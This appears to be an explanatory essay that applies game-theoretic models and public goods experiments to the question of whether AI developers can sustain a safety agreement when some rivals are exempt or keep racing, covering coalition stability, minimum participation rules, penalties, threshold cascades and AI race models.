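When restraint is very valuable, even a small group has good reason to continue after a departure, so members can leave without ending the agreement. When restraint is barely worthwhile, the group needs everyone, but cooperation gains them little. McEvoy and Stranlund also conclude, crediting Barrett, that cooperation is greatest when countries need it least. So having few actors does not guarantee success. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), three countries are too many for full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others.

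Repeating the choice seems to give developers a reason to stay. Suppose the ten developers choose again every year, and all threaten to abandon the agreement for good if anyone breaks it. A developer that breaks it gets 2.7 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 every year. It does better to keep its word if it values next year's payoff at least 26 per cent as much as this year's. By this calculation, a large agreement is easier to sustain than a small one. Members of an agreement of four have only 0.2 a year to lose, so they would have to value next year's payoff at least 78 per cent as much as this year's.

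But carrying out the threat would hurt the other nine as well. After a breach, they could each get 2 a year by forgiving the offender and starting again, so the threat would do little to deter a country that expected forgiveness. Barrett's second model is so pessimistic because it counts only punishments that are "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the countries would not agree to call them off when the time came.

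### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In the simple model, restraint is all or nothing. Harstad (2024) shows in *On International Cooperation* that allowing degrees of restraint makes the result worse. In his example, each further step of restraint is a greater burden than the last, and the members choose the level that is best for the group. A larger group chooses more restraint because each step benefits more members.

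In an example with convenient numbers, a developer that holds back by an amount *x* gives every other developer a benefit of *x* and loses *x*²/2 itself. Three members each hold back by 2. Each receives 4 from the other two and loses 2, a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the remaining two cut their effort to 1 each, and the one that left still gains 2. It is as well off as before, so an agreement among three just holds. Four members would each hold back by 3 and gain 4.5, but one that left would gain 6. The limit is three whatever the size of the benefits and losses, because changing either one scales both sides of the comparison equally. If all ten developers stayed in, each would gain 40.5.

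Other versions of the model give different numbers of signatories. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, point out that Barrett's simulations allowed anything from two signatories to every country, depending on the parameters, and that he had not ruled out negative emissions. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a model in which the signatories act first and the outsiders respond. With more than four countries, they found exactly one stable agreement, with two, three or four signatories. An agreement of that size leaves its signatories nearly as badly off as an agreement of any size could.

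Differences between the actors may not help hold an agreement together, even though some have more to gain than others. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, allowed countries to differ in how much pollution harms them and found no larger stable coalitions. Sometimes the differences broke up an agreement that would have been stable among identical countries.

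A more questionable assumption is that a member which leaves expects the others to stay. Harstad describes models with "farsighted" members, who consider where a chain of departures would end. Suppose that eight of the ten developers belong, each getting 1.4, and that a developer which leaves cannot return. If one left, more would follow, because each of the remaining seven would get 1.1 but could expect 1.2 as an outsider once the agreement had shrunk to its stable core of four. The first developer to leave would also end up with 1.2, less than the 1.4 it gave up, so an agreement of eight is stable. An agreement of nine is not stable, because a developer that leaves it knows that the other eight will stay, and it gets 2.4 instead of 1.7.

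In Harstad's version, which allows degrees of restraint, the agreements that are stable when members are farsighted have 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 members. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2002), in *International Environmental Agreements*, also find that foresight can support much larger agreements, though not always efficient ones. These results depend on members correctly predicting several rounds of one another's departures, which is hard to do.

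Most of these models also allow only one agreement. Once four of the ten developers have formed theirs, four of the remaining six could form a second. Each of those four would then get 8 × 0.3 − 1 = 1.4 instead of the 1.2 it gets as an outsider. If one of them left, the other three in its group would do better to stop holding back too, so the one that left would get only 1.2 again. The same now holds for the first group. Two separate agreements keep eight developers holding back, while a single agreement of the same kind keeps only four. American companies might form one and Chinese companies the other. Harstad similarly reports that two treaties can leave every country better off than one global treaty.

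The length of an agreement matters too. Countries in Harstad's model invest in clean technology between negotiations. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to cut more at the next round. If that round is near, countries invest too little, which economists call a hold-up problem. If one expected member stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement, hoping that the absent country will join next time. Every country then invests little, which hurts the absent country too and gives it a stronger reason to join from the start. The coalition can then be much larger than three, provided that the hold-up problem is serious enough to deter absence but not so serious that the others would refuse to sign a short agreement.

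All the calculations so far also assume that members keep their promises. In the agreement of four, a developer that secretly stopped holding back would get 0.9 instead of 0.2, while the other three would each lose 0.1 without knowing why. McEvoy and Stranlund quote Barrett's view that free riding by outsiders is the real obstacle, and that members will comply once they have solved it. They object that this holds only if members can observe one another perfectly and at no cost. In that case, everyone would see any cheating, and it would end the agreement just as leaving does.

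In their own model, the members pay for an inspector who can impose fines. If inspection costs each member 0.3, membership costs 1.3 and the smallest group that gains has five members instead of four. Each member still gets 0.2, each outsider gets 1.5, and the total for all ten surprisingly rises from 8 to 8.5. Costly inspection makes each member harder to do without. It also rules out some agreements altogether, because the costs may exceed the gains from even full membership.

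### Waiting until enough have joined

If an agreement is stable only when one departure would end it, its drafters can try to write that condition into its terms. A **minimum participation rule** does this by keeping the agreement from taking effect until a stated number of actors have joined. Such rules are common in environmental treaties, where the temptation to free ride is strong. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) examines why countries that would like to free ride agree to be constrained by such a rule.

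In their model, countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. The minimum sustains an agreement among some of the countries. Carraro and colleagues use this to explain why countries that don't intend to sign often accept the rule too. The example of the ten developers suggests a reason. An outsider gains 0.3 from each member, so a developer that expects to stay out still prefers a high minimum, as long as the others can reach it without its help.

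If the agreement requires all ten developers to join, any one of them can block it by refusing. Each gets a payoff of 2 by joining and nothing by refusing, so all ten join. If the agreement requires only eight, each of the eight members gets 1.4 and stays because all of them would get nothing if one withdrew.

Developers may not believe that the rule will be enforced. Suppose nine have joined and the tenth refuses. Under the rule, the nine should abandon the agreement and get nothing. But they could change the rule, go on without the tenth and get 1.7 each. A developer that foresees this will refuse to join and collect 2.7. Another of the nine can then try the same thing, since eight would also rather go on than give up. The same reasoning applies until only four members remain. If one of those four left, the other three would be better off giving up. If members can rewrite the minimum whenever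 they like, it gets them no better an agreement than they could have had without it.

The threat doesn't have to be certain, though. If the tenth developer thinks there is a probability *q* that the nine will give up, refusing is worth 2.7 × (1 − *q*) to it on average. Once *q* passes about 26 per cent, that is less than the 2 it would get by joining. A rule that is slow or embarrassing to change may therefore be credible enough. The members could make it slow to change by requiring every member's legislature to ratify any new minimum. They also need a matching rule for departures, since a condition on when the agreement starts doesn't settle what happens if someone leaves afterwards.

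Requiring all ten developers to join is dangerous when one of them will refuse in any case. Suppose restraint costs one developer 3.5 instead of 1. It would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 even if everyone joined, so no threat to abandon the agreement can persuade it to join. A minimum of ten members then leaves everyone with nothing, while a minimum of nine gives the other nine 1.7 each, and the agreement still fails if any of them leaves. This is a good argument for setting the minimum slightly below full membership. But the lower minimum also gives each of the ten a reason to claim that its costs are too high, because the one developer left outside gets 2.7.

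### Paying or penalising outsiders

Members could also pay outsiders to join. The fifth developer needs 0.7 to make up for what it would lose by joining, and its restraint is worth 0.3 to each of the four members, or 1.2 in all. If each member pays 0.175, each one's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.325. But any one of them could then leave, stop paying and collect 1.2, since the four who remained would still gain by holding back. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that payments alone have virtually no effect on what a self-enforcing agreement can achieve. According to Harstad, Barrett's later work found an exception for very unequal countries, where a large coalition may be impossible without payments.

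Staying out saves a developer 0.7 however many members there are, so any penalty on outsiders above 0.7 makes joining the better choice. With a penalty of 0.8 and four members, an outsider gets 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 but would get 0.5 by joining. With nine members, the last outsider gets 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 but would get 2 by joining. Once all ten have joined, no one is penalised and each gets 2.

In practice, a penalty usually gets heavier as more members impose it. Losing access to one company's chips or cloud services is a nuisance, but losing access to nine companies' could be ruinous. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.12 on every outsider.

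| Members | Total penalty on each outsider | Would another developer join? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | No |
| 6 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 9 | 1.08 | Yes |

With seven members, none gains by leaving, because the remaining six would penalise it by 0.72. Every outsider gains by joining, so the agreement grows until all ten belong. With only four or five members, outsiders accept the penalty and stay out. Barrett describes the same effect for trade sanctions, which the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used against non-members. The decision to join becomes an assurance problem, although supplying the public good remains a prisoner's dilemma.

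Members have to be willing to impose the penalty even though they lose something by doing so, such as sales. Suppose each member loses 0.05 for every outsider it penalises. With nine members and one holdout, each member would lose 0.05 of the 1.7 it gets from the agreement, and would gain 0.3 if the holdout joined. With seven members and three outsiders, each member would lose 0.15 of its 1.1. With four members and six outsiders, each member would lose 0.30, more than the 0.2 it gets from the agreement, and the outsiders would still not join. The founders could avoid this loss by delaying penalties until seven developers have joined, but they would then need another way to bring in the fifth, sixth and seventh.

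## Does one exemption lead others to leave?

In the simple model of a self-enforcing agreement, a developer leaves because it expects the others to carry on without it. People who want the same rules for everyone often have a different worry. They fear that one developer will get an exemption, that others will leave because they no longer trust the arrangement, and that those departures will drive out the rest. The argument runs as follows:

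1. Developers restrain themselves only if they are assured that the others do too.
2. A known exemption weakens that assurance.
3. Every departure weakens it further for those who remain.
4. The members must therefore refuse all exemptions.

The argument works only if restraint is an assurance problem, since assurance does nothing to stop developers from racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Do people hold back only if others do?

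Economists have tested this with small groups playing for money. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or pay it into a common project, which returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Each token paid in therefore left the student 0.6 tokens worse off and returned 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole.

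Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The groups played only once, so nobody could build a reputation. A random draw made the table binding for one member of each group, which gave the students a reason to answer truthfully.

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Another 13 contributed nothing, regardless of what the others did. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only one student offered the same positive amount in every case, a single token. This fits the argument's assumption that hardly anyone will contribute regardless of what others do, but almost a third of the students would not have contributed even if assured that the others would.

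The conditional cooperators also adjusted their contributions gradually, rather than contributing everything until someone defected and then nothing. Most of them gave slightly less than the others' average, and only 11.9 per cent of the entries in their tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this shortfall is why contributions fall in almost all repeated public goods experiments.

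One free rider can drive down contributions even when everyone else is willing to cooperate. Suppose nine of ten players start by contributing 20 each, and the tenth never contributes. In every later round, each of the nine matches the average of what everyone else gave in the round before. Their contributions then fall by a ninth each round and drop below half their starting level after six rounds. In a group of four with one free rider, the others' contributions fall by a third each round and drop below half after two.

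But full participation may not prevent the decline. If all ten contribute and each gives 10 per cent less than the others' average, contributions fall by a tenth each round, nearly as fast as with the free rider. A rule that fixes how much each member has to contribute would help in that case.

The calculation also assumes that the nine include the free rider when they work out the average. If they compared themselves only with one another, they would keep contributing 20 each. Members of a safety regime may therefore be able to tolerate an outsider if they judge their efforts only against those of other members. This is easier when the outsider is a minor competitor than when it is taking their customers.

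### What an exemption does to the other members

An exemption does not necessarily change what other developers expect. If the exempt developer lacks the chips to train a frontier model, the others already know it will stay below the limit. They may know more about its conduct than about the conduct of a member that signs and cheats in secret.

Whether one exemption leads to others depends partly on why it was granted. If a developer wins an exemption by objecting loudly, every other developer can object too. An exemption for companies below a certain amount of computing power sets a less dangerous precedent, because companies above that amount cannot claim it.

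Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested how people respond when they know someone will stay outside. Of the 164 participants in their Amsterdam experiments, 88 could form a binding agreement. These 88 played in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 20 points each per round. They first said whether they were willing to be bound to contribute everything. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and voted on whether to go ahead. A single vote against stopped the agreement. If it went ahead, its members shared a cost of 2 points and had to contribute all their points, while the others could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

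In half of these groups, each point contributed returned 0.4 to every player, and in the other half 0.65. These returns give the following payoffs if outsiders contribute nothing:

| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement, nobody contributes** | 20 | 20 |
| **Three join: each member** | 23.3 | 38.3 |
| **Three join: the outsider** | 44 | 59 |
| **All four join: each member** | 31.5 | 51.5 |

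Players usually rejected agreements with only three members, even though those members would have done better than if nobody contributed. Players who cared only about their own points should have accepted. When exactly three players were willing, the agreement went ahead only 23 per cent of the time at the lower return and 37 per cent at the higher. When all four were willing, it went ahead 69 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively.

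This is good evidence that people dislike agreements with someone outside, but it doesn't show that the outsider weakened the members' assurance that the others would contribute. Members had to contribute everything, so each knew what the other two would do. Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections by fairness. At the lower return, voting no makes sense for a player who minds each point of the outsider's lead as much as losing about 0.16 of a point. At the higher return, that figure rises to 0.89. This fits the finding that players rejected three-member agreements less often when they had more to lose.

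The low acceptance rates may also make objections look more common than they were. If the three votes were independent, an acceptance rate of 23 per cent would mean that each player voted yes about 61 per cent of the time. Most members may have been willing to go ahead but were blocked by one of the others. A safety regime that let willing developers proceed after a majority vote could therefore go ahead despite objections that would have stopped these groups.

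Players also lost fairly little by voting no, because they still made some voluntary contributions in rounds without an agreement. At the lower return, these contributions averaged 4.2 points and left each player with about 22.5 points on average, compared with 23.3 in an agreement of three. At the higher return, the difference was nearly 5 points.

Some players may also have rejected small agreements as a tactic. Each player stayed with the same three others for 20 rounds, so a rejection could show the fourth player that free riding would not work. Over time, agreements among all four became more common while smaller ones did not, which is consistent with the tactic working. But a better understanding of the game could have had the same effect.

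Allowing people to form agreements raised contributions overall. At the lower return, the average contribution was 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in groups without that option. At the higher return, it was 14.1 compared with 12.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Members may also leave because they think the agreement can no longer succeed. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001, the Australian environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans. A member with that worry might stay if the remaining members could still reach the goal, while one who objects to unfairness might leave anyway.

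### When one departure leads to another

Whether the first departure causes more depends on how many others must leave before each remaining member does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this kind of process with a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose a square contains 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

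The process also works in reverse. Suppose each of the ten developers stays in an agreement only if a certain number of others stay, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. While all ten belong, each sees nine others, so all of them stay. If the developer with threshold 0 refuses to take part, the remaining nine each see only eight others, so the one with threshold 9 leaves. The remaining eight then see seven others, so the one with threshold 8 leaves. This continues until no one is left.

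The result is very different if another developer is the one to refuse.

| Threshold of the developer that refuses | Thresholds of those that follow it out | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 9 |
| 6 | 7 to 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 to 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0 |

The developer with threshold 9 is the most reluctant, since it stays only if everyone else does. If it refuses, no one else leaves, because each of the others needs at most eight other developers to stay. The developer with threshold 0 would hold back even if no one else did, so it would probably leave only if something else changed, such as its owner. In this example, then, the agreement loses only one member if it exempts the company most likely to demand an exemption.

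Now suppose that every developer has a threshold of 6. If three refuse, the other seven stay, because each still has six others taking part. If a fourth refuses, the remaining six each have only five others, and they all leave. These developers are more demanding on average than the earlier ten, whose average threshold was 4.5, but their agreement holds if any three refuse.

Small changes in the thresholds can also stop a chain of departures. In the example of developers with thresholds from 0 to 9, lowering the threshold of 8 to 7 is enough. If the developer with threshold 0 refuses, the one with threshold 9 still leaves, but the other eight stay because each sees seven others still taking part. Macy and Evtushenko explain in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter moved attention from people's average interest in collective action to how that interest is distributed.

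An agreement that forms easily may be the most fragile. If the developers' thresholds run from 0 to 9, they can join one at a time, starting with the one that needs nobody else. If every threshold is 6, nobody will go first, and seven developers have to join together. A minimum participation rule could get them started. But once all of them have joined, no single refusal can bring the agreement down.

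Nobody knows the developers' thresholds. A developer that wants to keep its rivals bound can claim that it will leave if even one of them gets an exemption, and the others cannot easily tell whether it is bluffing. Past behaviour may not reveal the thresholds either. Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what their group did, since two nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways. An agreement that survived one exemption might have collapsed if one more developer had left.

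The thresholds also give every developer equal weight, but a company may care only about its closest competitor. Suppose the ten developers are ranked by capability, and each stays only if the one immediately behind it stays. If the tenth leaves, the ninth follows, then the eighth, and so on up to the leader. If the leader leaves first, nobody follows. The reverse happens if each developer watches the one immediately ahead. Members would need to know who is watching whom to tell which exemptions would lead others to leave.

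### What members can do besides leave

Even if an exemption upsets the other members, they don't have to respond by dropping their own restraint. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that players punished free riders heavily, although doing so was costly and brought them no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* draws on such research to recommend giving cooperators a way to punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Without one, they can punish a defector only by cooperating less, which also hurts the other cooperators.

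People will even choose to join groups in which others can punish them. A 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach put 84 participants in groups of 12. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, describes that experiment and reports a repeat with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute. In the community with sanctions, players could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

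In the original experiment, 63 per cent initially chose the community without sanctions. The minority who accepted sanctions earned less in the early rounds, partly because sanctions cost tokens. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen sanctions, and they contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community. They also earned more, 51.4 compared with 41.9. In five of the seven cities, the replication met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent ended up choosing sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance.

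So people moved into the stricter community even though they were free to leave it and those outside had earned more at first. But each community kept the benefit of its own contributions, so outsiders gained nothing from what members contributed. A safety regime resembles this experiment when it offers something that only members get, such as shared testing facilities, but not when the benefit is a lower risk of a worldwide disaster, which outsiders get as well.

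Members can also make up for what an outsider fails to contribute. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game in which members of a group contribute towards a shared target, and everyone suffers if the group misses it. Suppose that six players need 120 points. They can give 20 each, or five of them can give 24 each while one gives nothing. If missing the target means losing everything, the five are much better off giving the extra 4 points, even if they resent the sixth player. Groups in games of this kind still often miss the target, because the players fail to coordinate in the final rounds.

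Uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies may do more harm than a free rider. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that when players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made collective action virtually certain. They still cooperated when they did not know how bad the damage would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold lay. AI developers face this second kind of uncertainty, since nobody can state the level of capability at which systems become uncontrollable. Getting all ten to join would not remove it, although better measurement of the risk might reduce it.

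Communication can help the remaining members tolerate a shortfall. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that, in another climate game, messages about players' feelings and expectations had no effect on genuine free riders but helped cooperative players keep going when the group had fallen behind. In Granovetter's terms, the messages may have lowered the thresholds of players already willing to cooperate. Members of a safety regime might therefore gain more by reassuring one another than by arguing with the holdout.

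And if a developer will stay out whatever happens, refusing it an exemption may only cost the others their agreement.

### Can abstention keep cooperation alive?

Some mathematical models suggest that the freedom to stay out can help cooperation. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) model a large population with three types of player in *Volunteering as Red Queen mechanism for co-operation in public goods games*. Cooperators join a common project and contribute 1 to it. Defectors join but contribute nothing. "Loners" stay out and receive a small fixed income, whatever the others do.

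From time to time, a random group is invited to play. Each cooperator pays 1, and defectors pay nothing. The total is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all who take part, including the defectors. If *S* players take part and *n* of them cooperate, each defector gets *rn*/*S* and each cooperator gets *rn*/*S* − 1. Loners, who choose not to play, get less than *r* − 1, the amount each player would get if everybody took part and cooperated.

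Suppose *r* is 3. In a group of five, a cooperator gets back 3/5 = 0.6 for every 1 it contributes, so contributing is a loss. If three of the five stay out, the remaining two each get back 3/2 = 1.5 for every 1 they contribute, so even a selfish player profits from contributing.

This produces a cycle. When most players cooperate, defectors earn the most, so they multiply. Once defectors are common, the project yields so little that players do better by staying out. When most players are loners, the few who take part play in small groups, and cooperation becomes profitable again. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online account of the model, Semmann and colleagues confirmed these cycles in an experiment published in 2003.

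Cooperators can increase even though a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten, where *r* is 5. In one group, eight cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4 each. In the other, two cooperators earn nothing and eight defectors earn 1 each. Across the two groups, the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average defector only 1.6, because most of the cooperators are in the more productive group.

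In the version of the model with steady cycles, abstention keeps cooperation from dying out, but in the long run the players do no better than if the project had never existed. All three types earn the same average income over time, and it equals the loners' income.

The mechanism also depends on two conditions that don't hold for protection against a global disaster: only those who take part receive the benefit, and each gets a larger share when fewer take part. In the earlier example of ten developers, each one's restraint cost it 1 and gave every developer a benefit of 0.3. If eight left, each remaining developer would still get only 0.3 from its own restraint, because the eight outsiders would go on receiving the same benefit, so restraint would not become profitable as the group shrank.

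Loners must also have a safe income, but a rival's disaster could ruin even a developer that has stopped training frontier models. A developer that leaves the agreement but keeps racing counts as a defector rather than a loner.

### From students to companies and governments

The participants in these experiments played for small sums. Those in Kosfeld and colleagues' study earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours. The executives of a frontier developer decide on behalf of investors and employees, and may be less willing than a student to give up a profitable agreement just because a rival profits more. That would make exemptions easier to tolerate than the experiments suggest. Governments might behave more like the students, since voters can punish a leader who accepts a heavier burden than other countries.

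Members also have much more to lose by leaving if the alternative is a catastrophe. Players rejected three-member agreements less often when contributions were more productive, which suggests that high stakes make people more tolerant of outsiders. But this comparison covers only two levels of return, and high stakes can keep developers in a regime only if they believe the danger is real.

Competition could have the opposite effect. In most of these games, players get a fresh endowment each round, so an outsider's gains don't make it stronger in the next. But a developer outside a limit on capabilities could keep pulling further ahead. Members might accept the exemption in the first year and find it unacceptable by the third, even if they are just as willing to cooperate.

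Participants in the experiments were also anonymous, whereas the leading AI developers know one another and can respond to a particular rival. Fischbacher and colleagues predicted widespread free riding for anonymous interactions. The leading developers are few, like the laboratory groups of four and twelve. But Lo Iacono and colleagues, whose seven laboratories were all in Europe, caution against extending their results to places with different cultural traditions, and an AI agreement would have to hold between American and Chinese companies.

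## Can AI developers slow down while a rival does not?

A developer outside the regime that keeps racing can extend its lead each year. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how cautious a developer can be without falling too far behind a rival that refuses to slow down.

### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and influential model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* measures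 enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, the probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. If *μ* and enmity, *e*, are both 1, two teams face a 50 per cent risk and five teams an 80 per cent risk. Extra teams add danger because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. Halving enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five.

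If every team knows every capability, the leader's caution depends on its lead, Δ. When the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up has to drop to *s* − Δ to overtake it. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it can be completely safe.

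This assumes that the runner-up also fears a disaster. If it takes no precautions regardless of what the leader does, a leader with the same lead of 0.3 has to keep its own safety level below 0.3 to win, which means a risk of disaster above 70 per cent. So in this example the leader can be only half as cautious against a reckless rival as against a calculating one.

### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

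Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply a similar model to two rival states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states, while a win by a pausing state carries no such risk. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that bad.

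The result depends on four variables:

- **Capability gap (Δ).** This is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard, with 0 meaning that they are level.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*).** A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (*C*).** This is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe. It can be greater than 1, since a catastrophe may be worse than a victory is good.
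- **Technological uncertainty (*σ*).** The higher it is, the less the capability gap determines who wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ sets how much chance affects the outcome. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. So if the leader pauses and the laggard races, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.05.

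We can work through an example with the formulas in the paper's appendix, starting with the leader's payoff. The example assumes a gap of 0.2, a winner's advantage of 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a loss of 2 from a catastrophe.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

When the leader pauses and the laggard races, for example, the leader still wins 62 per cent of the time and gets a payoff of 1. In the other 38 per cent it loses, and the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers its payoff by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 on average. Its expected payoff is 0.62 − 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.51.

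Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing, so the only stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It is unfair to the leader, whose chance of losing is 38 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if both raced. But the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to 5.7 per cent, and both states are better off than if both raced. In this case, restraint doesn't depend on everyone following the same rules.

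In the other three outcomes, both race ("Preemption"), both pause ("Safe Harmony"), or both face an assurance problem, where each races or pauses depending on what it expects the other to do ("Trust"). With *W* still at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the following costs of catastrophe produce each outcome.

| Capability gap | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
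| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A leader pauses while a laggard races only if its lead is large enough, which with these numbers means more than about 0.134. That is nearly as much as the 0.15 that the laggard gains by racing. Anything that widens the lead, such as limits on the laggard's chip supply, makes the leader's restraint easier to sustain. The laggard will also pause if it has less to fear from losing. At a lead of 0.2, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which the laggard pauses from 3.6 to 2.2.

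A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so pausing is closer to slow and careful development than to a halt. The two states also choose only once, so the model does not include the laggard catching up or the leader's response to that.

### Pausing until the rival catches up

Fudenberg and Koh allow the gap to change over time. In their model, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the firm that is behind races without slowing down until it draws level. The leader may stop at once or run ahead for a while first. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops, because it would give up too much by waiting. If it does stop, the other firm eventually catches up, and the two advance together at the speed of safety research.

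A developer that is behind can therefore race without undermining the leader's restraint, at least for a time. The leader's choice depends on what the rival will do when it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, level with safety research, and its rival has 0.10. If the rival will slow down once it draws level, the leader can bring about lasting safety by slowing down now. If the rival will keep racing, the leader makes a profit of 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing, but 1.5 per cent more, 0.3448, by racing from the start, so it races. A firm that gave even a little weight to the harm a disaster would do to others might choose differently.

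Greater danger can make restraint worthwhile even beside a rival that never slows. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, *β* the rate at which it falls with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives once the leader is ahead of safety research. If that rate is constant, Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

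- Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).
- Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is no more than (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the danger cutoff is 0.5 if the rival will reciprocate restraint and 1 if it always races. Above 1, a leader that is level with safety research gains by holding back for a while, even if its rival never slows. The cutoff is twice as high in this example because holding back while the other firm races sacrifices all of *α*, whereas racing against a firm that responds in kind raises profit only by the difference between *α* and *β*.

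Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Funding more safety research might therefore make it easier for a coalition to sustain its own restraint, even if it cannot persuade an outsider to slow down.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond to a rival's speed only if it can observe that speed. AI developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each firm learns of the other's progress after a delay of *L*. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the other reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the other races from then on.

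The longest delay at which the firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a maximum delay of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but a 50% higher hazard makes the maximum delay nearly seven times as long. If the hazard is 1 or more, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, but if it is below 0.5, they cannot sustain it with even a short delay. Racing is an equilibrium in this version regardless of the delay.

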